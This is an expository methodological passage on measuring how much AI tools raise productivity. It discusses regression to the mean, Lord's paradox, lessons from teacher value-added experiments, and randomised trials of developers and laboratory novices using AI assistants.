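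Neither result would reveal a hidden factor that starts at the same time as AI use, like the one in Goldhaber and Chaplin's simulation. The Microsoft rollout date, 5 January, was the first Monday after the holidays, when many people also start new projects. If an engineer moved to a new codebase that week and tried an agent because it suited the new work, her autumn record would look ordinary. Past output is also a poor measure of how well someone will work with AI. Two engineers with identical records may differ greatly in how well they break a job into pieces an agent can handle, and the one who does this better is more likely to keep using the agent. An estimate based on engineers like her may be right for them but too high for colleagues who haven't started using AI.

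## Before-and-after comparisons and regression to the mean

The simplest way to estimate uplift is to measure people's work before and after they get an AI tool and attribute the difference to the tool. This needs no comparison group, so it avoids the problem of comparing users with people who chose not to use the tool. But the first measurement depends partly on luck, and people who had unusually good or bad luck the first time will usually score closer to average the second time, even without the tool. This regression to the mean can make a tool that helps everyone equally appear to help weak performers and harm strong ones.

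### Why extreme scores move back

Suppose a score X is the sum of a person's true level T and an error E, which averages zero and is unrelated to T:

X = T + E

In these terms, the reliability of the scores is

r = Var(T) / Var(X)

On a second test the person has the same T and a fresh error, E′, so the second score is X′ = T + E′. The two scores have only T in common, which makes their covariance Var(T). The slope of the line that best predicts the second score from the first is this covariance divided by the variance of the first score. That is Var(T) / Var(X), or r. The line passes through the mean, m, so

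expected second score = m + r(X − m)

On a test with a mean of 50 and a reliability of 0.6, someone who scored 35 was 15 points below the mean. On average, 60% of that distance is real and 40% is bad luck, so people who scored 35 will average 50 − 0.6 × 15 = 41 next time. People who scored 65 will average 59. The overall spread of scores doesn't shrink, because other people have extreme luck on the second test.

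Now suppose everyone gets an AI tool before the second test, and it adds exactly 3 points to each person's score.

| First score | Second score without AI | Second score with AI | Before-and-after change | Difference from control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 41 | 44 | +9 | +3 |
| 50 | 50 | 53 | +3 | +3 |
| 65 | 59 | 62 | −3 | +3 |

The weak seem to gain 9 points and the strong to lose 3. The last column subtracts the change in a control group of people who had the same first scores and took the second test without AI. Their scores regress by the same amount, so the subtraction removes the effect of regression to the mean.

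Across all the staff, the before-and-after change averages 3, which is correct. Regression to the mean distorts the comparison when someone selects or sorts people by the same score that serves as their baseline. Employers do this whenever they offer help to staff who have just had a bad quarter. For people who scored 35, two-thirds of the recovery would have happened anyway.

A firm without a control group can take a second baseline. If it picks people by their January scores, it can test them again in February and give them the tool in March. Those who scored 35 in January will average 41 in February and 44 in March, so the firm would estimate the tool's effect as the 3-point gain from February to March. This works only if luck in January is unrelated to luck in February. If a slump lasts through both months and lifts in March, the firm will mistake the recovery for an effect of the tool.

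### Does AI help the weakest most?

Several well-known studies of early AI assistants found that weaker performers gained the most, and people often cite these studies as evidence that AI narrows skill gaps. The studies' results depend to different degrees on how the researchers handled regression to the mean.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, ran a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants first did an assessment task without AI to measure their baseline skill. Some then did a similar task with GPT-4. Those in the lower half on the assessment improved by 43% and those in the upper half by 17%, "compared to their own scores" rather than to the control group's.

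A pattern like this can arise when AI helps everyone equally. Suppose the two halves average 4 and 6 out of 10 on the first task, and reliability is 0.5. Without AI, they would average 4.5 and 5.5 on the second task. If AI adds 1.5 points to everyone's score, they average 6 and 7, a gain of 50% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half. Part of the difference is regression to the mean, and part comes from dividing the same number of points by a smaller baseline. Compared with a control group working without AI, the gains would be 33% and 27%. The real consultants may well have had unequal benefits, but the 43% and 17% are weak evidence of that.

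Noy and Zhang (2023) made better use of their control group in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave about 450 professionals two writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT for the second. Graders from the same occupations marked the work, and the first task's grade served as the measure of baseline skill. The correlation between the first and second grades was about 0.5 in the control group and about half that in the ChatGPT group.

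If grades are about equally spread on both tasks, someone 2 points below average on the first task will be about 1 point below on the second without AI, and about half a point below with ChatGPT. The control group closed 1 point of the gap without the tool, so someone who looked only at the ChatGPT group and credited the tool with all 1.5 points would overstate its effect. The remaining half-point is evidence that ChatGPT narrowed the differences in grades, but not that people's skills became more equal. Most participants with ChatGPT submitted its output with little or no editing, so their grades partly measured ChatGPT's writing.

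In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; journal version 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. They ranked agents by an index of speed, success in resolving problems and customer satisfaction in the months before the agents got the tool. Less skilled agents improved in speed and quality. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

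An index covering months of conversations is much less noisy than a grade for one task, so there should be less regression to the mean. To remove what remains, researchers would need to compare low-ranked agents who got the tool with equally low-ranked agents who were still waiting for it. New agents also gained more than experienced ones. This result is more reassuring because length of service isn't a noisy test score, so regression to the mean can't explain it. But new agents improve quickly even without AI, so researchers need to compare them with other new agents who don't have the tool.

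In one trial, AI widened the gap instead of narrowing it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave a random selection of small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses had been doing well benefited, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did worse with the adviser than without it. The owners chose which advice to ask for and follow, whereas Noy and Zhang's participants could hand in what ChatGPT wrote.

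A control group removes the false narrowing, but a noisy baseline can still hide some of the real narrowing. Suppose AI helps people whose true level is 35 by 6 points more than people whose true level is 65. At a reliability of 0.6, people who score 35 and 65 on the baseline test have true levels averaging 41 and 59. Those averages differ by 18 points instead of 30, so the benefit will appear to differ by 3.6 points instead of 6. Simple before-and-after gains therefore exaggerate how much more AI helps the weakest people, while a correct comparison using a short baseline test tends to understate the difference.

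Usage records can't replace a baseline measured without AI. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. Records like these can show how novices and experts do with the tool, but not how either group would do without it.

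### When scores reach the ceiling

A limit on the highest possible score can also make AI seem to help weaker people most, and a control group doesn't correct for this. Suppose AI improves everyone's work by an amount worth 10 points on a test marked out of 100. Someone who would have scored 60 gets 70, but someone who would have scored 96 can only get 100. Even a perfectly run randomised trial would show an effect of 10 points for the first person and 4 for the second.

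Researchers can check for this problem by counting how many people in the control group scored at or near the maximum. If many did, the task was too easy to show what AI adds for the best performers. Harder tasks help, and so does measuring something without an upper limit, such as how many cases a person completes. A task can also be so hard that novices fail with or without AI. Then only stronger participants can show a benefit, and AI will seem to widen the gap between them and novices.

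The quality of the AI system's output may also limit how high people score. If a model's draft would score 80 points and anyone can hand it in, a person who would have scored 50 without it gains 30, and a person who would have scored 80 gains nothing. The gap between them really has narrowed on this task, but it might not narrow on one where people have to find the draft's errors. A better model would also change the result. The studies of consultants and professional writers used models from 2022 and 2023, so their estimates of who gains most may not apply to people using current agents.

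### Pupils who had a bad year

Regression to the mean is a large part of what went wrong with the gain-score model of teacher value-added. In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, Rothstein found that the parts of pupils' gains that the model left unexplained were negatively correlated between adjacent grades, at −0.38 in mathematics and −0.37 in reading.

The correlation is negative because both gains use the fourth-grade score. A pupil's fourth-grade gain is A4 − A3 and her fifth-grade gain is A5 − A4. If she is ill on the day of the fourth-grade test, A4 is too low, which lowers the first gain and raises the second by the same amount. Suppose the tests have independent errors, each with variance v, and nothing else varies. Each gain then contains two errors and has a variance of 2v, while the shared error gives the two gains a covariance of −v. Their correlation is −v/(2v) = −0.5.

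Rothstein's −0.38 is close to that extreme. If pupils' real growth in one year is unrelated to their real growth in the next, about 76% (2 × 0.38) of the unexplained variation in mathematics gains is noise from the two tests used to measure each gain. Noise here includes real but temporary changes, such as a bad term after a family upheaval.

A teacher who receives pupils after they've had a bad year gets credit for their recovery. If 5 pupils in a class of 20 scored 8 points below their usual level last spring, their return to normal adds 2 points to the class's average gain. With random assignment, such luck would tend to even out over the years, but it won't if a principal regularly gives struggling pupils to the same teacher.

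### Lord's paradox

The lagged-score model adjusts for the baseline instead of using gain scores. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederic Lord showed that the two methods can give contradictory answers from the same data. In his example, a university weighs its students in September and June to see how its food affects them. The men's average weight doesn't change, and neither does the women's. One statistician concludes that the food affected both sexes the same way. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men weighed more in June, on average.

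The same thing can happen with an AI tool. Suppose a firm's research department averages 60 on a test of work quality and its support department averages 50. The 10-point difference is real and stable, and the test has a reliability of 0.6 within each department. The research department then gets an AI tool that has no effect on work quality. On a second test, the averages are still 60 and 50, so gain scores correctly show no effect.

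Adjusting for the baseline means comparing people who had the same first score, such as everyone who scored 55. In the research department these people were mostly having a bad day, and next time they average 60 − 0.6 × 5 = 57. In the support department they were mostly having a good day, and next time they average 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 53. After the adjustment, a useless tool therefore appears to add 4 points. This happens because each group regresses towards its own mean, so adjusting for the noisy baseline removes only 6 of the 10 points that separate the groups.

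Adjustment works if the firm uses the test score itself to decide who gets the tool. Suppose the staff all belong to one population with a mean of 50, and managers give the tool to everyone who scored above 50. The people with the tool averaged 55 on the first test, and the rest averaged 45. Part of that difference was luck, so if the tool still does nothing, the averages on the second test are 53 and 47. Gain scores make it look as if the tool lowered scores by 4 points, because the group with the tool fell by 2 and the other group rose by 2. Adjustment predicts a gap of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which matches the actual gap, so it correctly finds no effect.

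| How people got the useless tool | Gap at baseline | Gap later | Effect from gain scores | Effect after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By department, with stable differences | 10 | 10 | 0 | +4 |
| By baseline test score | 10 | 6 | −4 | 0 |

Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) is a standard way of adjusting for a baseline. Van Breukelen reports in *ANCOVA Versus CHANGE From Baseline in Nonrandomized Studies* (2013) that methodologists prefer it when researchers assign people at random or by the baseline score, but consider it questionable for groups that already existed. Lord was more pessimistic, writing that no procedure could be counted on to make "proper allowances for uncontrolled pre-existing differences between groups" (quoted in *An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox*, 2017).

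His warning applies to AI rollouts because firms rarely follow either rule exactly. A firm that gives a tool to whole offices or job grades is close to the first row of the table. A firm that rations licences by last quarter's figures is close to the second. If its managers also consider everything else they know about their staff, it is somewhere in between. If noise in the baseline is the only problem, the true effect lies between the two estimates, so an analyst should report both. With the numbers above, a tool that really added 3 points would produce estimates of 3 and 7 in the first case and −1 and 3 in the second.

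If AI users were already improving faster than other people, both estimates could be too high. A longer baseline doesn't fix this, but it brings the two estimates closer together. If the firm averaged four such baseline tests with unrelated errors, reliability within each department would rise from 0.6 to about 0.86, and the false effect in the first case would fall from 4 points to about 1.4.

### Forty-five times as much code

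Companies also publish before-and-after figures for their whole workforce. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported that its engineers contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes this figure from an amended version of the filing, along with Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

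Regression to the mean can't explain an increase like this. The baseline is a full year's average for all the engineers, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code merged per engineer had been constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer without help. Because the amount had been constant for years, AI very probably caused most of the increase in code. It is much less clear how much more useful work the engineers do, because what counts as a line of code and why people write it have changed since 2024.

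For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of 8 times the 2024 level and called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The third-quarter figure is more than five times as high. Better models could account for some of the increase, and so could a few engineers who run large teams of agents, since the filing gives a mean. If 95 of 100 engineers produced 8 times the old average and the other 5 produced 750 times, the mean would be about 45 times the old average.

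Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the earlier figure of 8 meant for the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. (Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.) The simplest version of the model treats research as a combination of coding and everything else. If coding took up a share β of researchers' time before AI, and code output has risen M times while other work has stayed the same, then

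researcher uplift = M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, productivity uplift is only 2.8. The researcher produces eight times as much code, but the other half of the job has not sped up.

The answer could depend on how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the simple formula. Kwa found that σ hardly matters when M is 8, because the model happens to be least sensitive to it when output rises about 7.4 times. In the same equations, σ matters much more when M is 45.

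| Increase in code | Hard to substitute (σ = 0.5) | Simple formula (σ = 1) | Easy to substitute (σ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 times | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 45 times | 3.7 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

So even if every line were as valuable as a line written in 2024, the 45-fold increase would be consistent with anything from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain. The low estimate would also require AI to make coding about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe.

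The lines are probably less valuable, since AI may use more of them to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and Kwa calculates that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the 8 by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, 4.4 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 2.

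People also write code that they would not have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. Such code has some value, but less than the code people used to spend their time on. People may write some of it mainly because working with agents is fun. After considering all this, Kwa's central guess was that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter.

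Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The poll at least addressed the missing result, Y(0), but respondents had to imagine it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

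The poll covered only the kinds of project that people would have worked on anyway, while a count of lines includes everything. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the uplift is what the fixes are worth to the company, rather than four years of saved labour.

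Making researchers faster doesn't speed up the company's progress by the same factor, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula in which a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. Kwa also says computing power currently triples each year, which by the same formula would make progress about 1.6 times as fast without any help from AI. A before-and-after comparison of how fast Anthropic's models improve would mix the effect of AI help with the effect of more computing power.

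Outsiders have examined Anthropic's internal evidence closely once, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

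## Randomised trials of teachers and of AI assistance

Adjusted comparisons and before-and-after comparisons both depend on an assumption about how people would have done without AI. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning people to groups by chance. The groups then have no systematic differences at the start in skill, motivation, recent performance or anything else, including things that nobody has measured.

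Even with random assignment, luck can put the stronger people in one group, especially when the groups are small. Researchers still have to choose what the control group is allowed to use. A trial also measures uplift only for the people who took part, who may differ from the people a regulator or employer cares about.

### How far luck can separate two groups

Suppose researchers randomly assign n people to each of two groups and measure everyone's baseline in standard deviations. If they did this many times, the gap between the groups' average baselines would centre on zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/n). With 10 people in each group, that standard deviation is 0.45, so luck alone produces a gap of more than 0.5 baseline standard deviations about 26% of the time.

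| People in each group | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance of a gap above 0.2 | Chance of a gap above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.45 | 65% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 48% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 32% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.2% |

The only developer trials that the Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 had groups of 8 to 10 people, which puts them in the top row.

A gap in baselines matters to the extent that the baseline predicts the outcome. If the two have a correlation of 0.7, a group that starts half a standard deviation ahead will tend to finish 0.35 ahead even if the tool is useless. An ordinary confidence interval allows for this kind of luck, which is one reason why small trials have such wide intervals. But researchers who measured the baseline can see which group was lucky, and correct for it:

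uplift = (average outcome with AI − average outcome without) − b × (average baseline with AI − average baseline without)

This is the lagged-score model again, where b is the number of extra outcome points that one extra baseline point predicts. In a randomised trial, both groups come from the same population and regress towards the same mean, so Lord's paradox doesn't arise.

Adjusting for the baseline also removes some of the variation between people within each group. If the correlation between baseline and outcome is ρ, the share of the outcome's variance that remains is 1 − ρ². When ρ is 0.7, that share is 0.51, so the adjustment improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants. Comparing gain scores (outcome minus baseline) is also right on average in a randomised trial. But when both scores have the same variance, gain scores have 2(1 − ρ) times that variance,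 which makes them less precise than ignoring the baseline if ρ is below 0.5.

| Correlation of baseline and outcome | Variance with no adjustment | Variance of gain scores | Variance after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

In Noy and Zhang's trial of professional writers, grades on the two tasks had a correlation of about 0.5 in the control group. Adjusting for a single short baseline task like theirs would therefore remove about a quarter of the variance in grades. A longer baseline test would remove more, but it would take more of participants' time. Researchers should choose the baseline before they see the results. Otherwise, they could try several adjustments and keep the one they like best.

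### Value-added under random assignment

Kane and Staiger (2008), in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*, describe a small experiment in Los Angeles much like the hypothetical one that Chetty and colleagues later used to define forecast bias. They first estimated teachers' value-added from years when schools had formed classes in the usual way. Then they took 78 pairs of teachers, each pair in the same school and grade, and randomly assigned two classes between the teachers in each pair.

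The coefficient λ is the rise in scores for each extra point of estimated value-added, and it equals 1 when there is no forecast bias. Kane and Staiger tested a model that controlled for earlier scores and the make-up of the class. They found that λ was 0.85 in mathematics and 0.99 in English, which suggests a forecast bias of 15% and 1%. But the 95% intervals ran from about 0.5 to 1.2 in mathematics and from about 0.4 to 1.5 in English. The experiment showed that value-added contained real information about teachers, but it could not rule out that half of the estimated differences in mathematics were spurious.

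The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, repeated the test on a much larger scale. *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers rated teachers in six school districts during 2009–10 and then randomly assigned classes to them for 2010–11. The main sample had 1,181 teachers of mathematics or English in grades 4 to 8. Schools grouped teachers of the same grade and subject and drew up the class lists, and the researchers randomly assigned the lists within each group. They predicted each teacher's effect from a combination of value-added, scores for videotaped lessons and pupil surveys, with most of the weight on value-added, so the experiment mainly tested this combination.

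Many pupils did not stay with the teacher that chance had given them. Some moved away or changed classes, and some schools ignored the assignment altogether. The share who stayed all year ranged from 66% in Dallas to 27% in Memphis. If the researchers had compared pupils by the teacher they actually had, sorting would have crept back in, because families and principals did not make these changes at random. They compared pupils by assigned teacher instead, whatever happened afterwards, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. To learn the effect of the actual teacher, they used a second step:

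effect of actual teacher = effect of assignment on pupils' scores ÷ effect of assignment on the rating of the teacher they actually had

Suppose the ratings predict that one teacher will raise scores by 10 points more than another. About 30% of the assigned differences remained after all the moves, so the predicted difference between the pupils' actual teachers is only 3 points on average. If the pupils assigned to the higher-rated teacher finish 2.9 points ahead, the ratio of the actual difference to the predicted one is 2.9 ÷ 3, or about 0.97. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that the trial's ratio was 0.96 on state tests, so the forecast bias was about 4%.

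Dividing by 0.3 also magnifies errors, turning an error of 0.05 in the effect of assignment into one of 0.17. Kane and colleagues recovered some precision by giving more weight to schools where pupils had stayed put, but the experiment was still much less precise than one would expect from 1,181 teachers.

By chance, the higher-rated teachers also got slightly better pupils. Among the pupils with test scores at the end of the year, those assigned to a teacher rated one unit higher had started 0.32 units higher in mathematics and 0.36 units higher in English. Neither gap was statistically significant at the 5% level, nor was a joint test of all the measured characteristics (p = 0.28). But the gaps were large compared with the effect the researchers were looking for. Because only 30% of the assigned difference remained, perfectly accurate ratings would have put pupils just 0.3 units ahead by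 the end of the year. If pupils keep 70% of a head start, the initial gap in mathematics would have added another 0.22. An unadjusted analysis would then have given an estimate of (0.30 + 0.22) ÷ 0.30, or about 1.7, when the true value was 1.

Kane and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores in their preferred analysis, so their result doesn't have this problem. But a baseline difference can be as large as the effect under study without being statistically significant, and researchers often treat differences that were "not significant" as harmless.

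### What the teacher experiments did not test

The experiment assigned teachers at random only within schools, so it can't show whether value-added is fair when a district compares teachers in different schools, as districts often do. The teachers and principals had also agreed to take part, and in the year before the experiment these teachers' pupils had started about 0.14 standard deviations ahead of other pupils in the same schools. Many classes for pupils with special needs or limited English could not join because they required a teacher with particular qualifications.

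A result near 1 also means only that the ratings predict gains correctly on average. Some teachers rated in the bottom tenth had classes that gained more than the classes of higher-rated colleagues. Kane and colleagues warn that anyone using the ratings for important decisions should expect errors about individual teachers.

The result was weaker for other outcomes. According to J-PAL, a teacher rated one unit higher raised scores by only 0.66 units on supplementary tests that asked pupils to write, analyse and apply concepts. *Validating Teacher Effects on Students' Attitudes and Behaviors* (Blazar, 2018) used random assignment to check estimates of teachers' effects on outcomes other than test scores. The estimates predicted real differences, but some had large biases. Blazar considers them better suited to matching teachers with training than to making decisions about their jobs.

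AI researchers could borrow both the design and the cautions of these experiments. A firm with 40 teams could use its ordinary records to predict how much each team would gain from an AI tool. It could then randomly choose which people in each team get the tool next quarter, and check whether the teams with larger predicted gains benefit more. If teams predicted to gain one point more than others gained only half a point more, the firm would know to halve similar predicted differences. A good result for the number of code changes would not validate the same method for code quality, and the firm would need to repeat the check when a much better model arrived.

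### Novices in a laboratory

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work relevant to biological risk. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group.

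Both groups could use the internet. The AI group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. They received the goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

Neither group could email anyone, use messaging apps or post questions on forums. This kept outside experts from doing the work, but it also made AI the only source of help that could respond to a participant's own problem. Outside the laboratory, a novice without AI might ask for help on a forum. If so, the trial would overstate what AI adds to the help people can already get.

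The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

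The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned the trial around completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while the experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the researchers' planning method, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

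The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and more people completed each step with AI than without in 21 of the 22 cases. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the early ones.

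After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. People with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, was 0.74 to 2.62. (Its upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. This analysis deserves less trust because it was unplanned, but it is still the better guide to the size of the effect because it uses far more information than nine completions. Mid-2025 models seem likely to help modestly with this kind of task, though a large benefit seems unlikely.

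Blinding makes the results more credible. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions ended, but before anyone involved in the analysis knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

### Balance and subgroups in the laboratory trial

The largest gap between the two groups on any continuous baseline measure was 0.18 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap of about this size, since the researchers compared more than a dozen measures and the standard deviation of a single gap is 0.16 with 76 people in each group. The groups were less balanced on education. In the AI group, 12 people had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 in the control group. This difference probably helped the AI group if it had any effect,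 but the two groups had very similar amounts of biology experience.

Participants filled in the baseline surveys during the fifth session, after several days of working with or without AI. That work could have changed their confidence and their opinion of language models, though not their age or education. The answers about confidence and language models are therefore not strictly baseline measures, and adjusting for them could remove part of AI's effect.

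The researchers also tested whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others. They did this only for cell culture, because success was too rare in most tasks. AI's effect did not differ significantly by reasoning ability (p = 0.90), earlier biology experience (p = 0.27), earlier experience with language models (p = 0.12) or number of YouTube searches (p = 0.38).

Testing who benefits most from AI takes far more people than the main comparison. If researchers split a trial in half, the difference between the effects estimated in each half has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people. A trial that could barely detect an average effect was very unlikely to find who benefited most. The results were compatible with AI helping experienced users of language models much less than beginners,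 and also with it helping them slightly more.

Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. But someone whose cells keep dying may ask the models many more questions than someone whose cells are fine, which could hide a benefit.

### Randomising tasks instead of people

A trial can also randomise pieces of work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of 16 developers who maintain large, publicly available software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks between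 February and June 2025, taking two hours per task on average.

On tasks where developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They were free to work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help. On the other tasks, METR banned generative AI but allowed search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

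METR could learn something from only 16 people because each developer served as their own control. Suppose N developers each do k tasks. Let P be the variance in completion time that comes from differences between people, and T the variance from differences between one person's tasks. If AI helps everyone equally, the variance of the estimated effect is

4(P + T/k) / N when researchers randomise people

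4T / (Nk) when researchers randomise tasks

The lower formula does not include P, because a fast developer is fast both with and without AI. With 16 developers, 15 tasks each, and P and T both equal to 0.5, the standard error is 0.37 when randomising people and 0.09 when randomising tasks. Randomising people would require 256 developers to reach a standard error of 0.09.

If AI helps some developers and slows others, having more tasks does not make up for having few developers. The 246 tasks give a fairly good estimate of the average effect on these 16 developers, but the effect on other maintainers of large projects is less certain, and the effect on programmers starting something new could be quite different. Becker and colleagues point out that their developers knew their code extremely well and that the models lacked much of the developers' unwritten knowledge of it. Developers accepted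 fewer than 44% of the assistant's suggestions, and some lost time checking code they then rejected.

Chance affected the raw result even with 246 tasks. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but the estimate fell to 19% after adjusting for developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI. The forecasts suggest that randomisation had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, though the imbalance was not statistically significant. They made a good baseline because developers wrote them before knowing which tasks they could use AI on, and because they had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times.

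This design suits work that comes in many separate pieces. It would have worked poorly in the laboratory trial, because a novice who learned a technique from AI on Monday would still know it on Tuesday without AI. This carry-over shrinks the measured difference between the two conditions. It may have affected the developers too, though probably less, since they already knew their projects well.

Randomising tasks also misses benefits that don't belong to any one task. Developers who list their work in advance include few of the jobs they would attempt only with AI, such as the software fixes that Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have made. A trial that gives some people AI for six months and measures everything they produce could capture those benefits, any gains from practice, and any loss of skill from relying on AI. It would need many more people, and an outcome harder to inflate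 than lines of code.

Developers could also choose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. If they saved the AI tasks for when they were tired, those tasks would take longer for a reason unrelated to the tool. Nobody reported doing this, but the researchers could not rule it out.

### What participants believed

The developers' beliefs about AI were wrong in direction as well as size.

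| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast of 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast of 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed after the trial that it took 80 minutes with AI. The trial's estimate was 119. Their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well, but they misjudged how their time with AI compared with the time the same task would have taken without it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, so they probably got some benefit from it that completion times did not show.

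The novices in the laboratory moved in the opposite direction. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. There is therefore no standard discount for people's estimates of their own uplift, such as those Anthropic's staff gave in the March 2026 poll. The developers misjudged tools from early 2025, and people using current agents may be more or less accurate. A trial that collects these beliefs alongside measured results can at least show how far off the beliefs are for one group and one set of tools.

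A single person can also change what a small trial seems to show about experience. Becker and colleagues initially found a speed-up of about 25% from AI for the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor. This suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a gain. Then a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and adding his tasks brought the estimated speed-up for developers with more than 50 hours to roughly zero.

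### Ten people and forty-seven people

In their study of computer-based biology, Zhang and colleagues found the most striking result of these trials, a roughly fourfold gain in accuracy. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The study combined two groups of novices with different backgrounds and tasks.

Ten people without scientific training answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Each person served as their own control, as in METR's trial, but the order of conditions was fixed instead of decided by coin flip. Participants could therefore work out which condition came next when they picked a task from a spreadsheet. A rule limited their choice by favouring the set of questions with the fewest answers so far, but flipping a coin after each pick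 would have removed the risk that harder questions ended up in one condition.

A study of ten people can look more precise than it is if each person answers many questions. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, but the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average gain among ten people then has a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, even if each of them answers a thousand questions. A 95% interval for the average gain among novices in general would run from about 9 to 31 points, so in this example AI clearly helps, but the size of its average benefit is uncertain.

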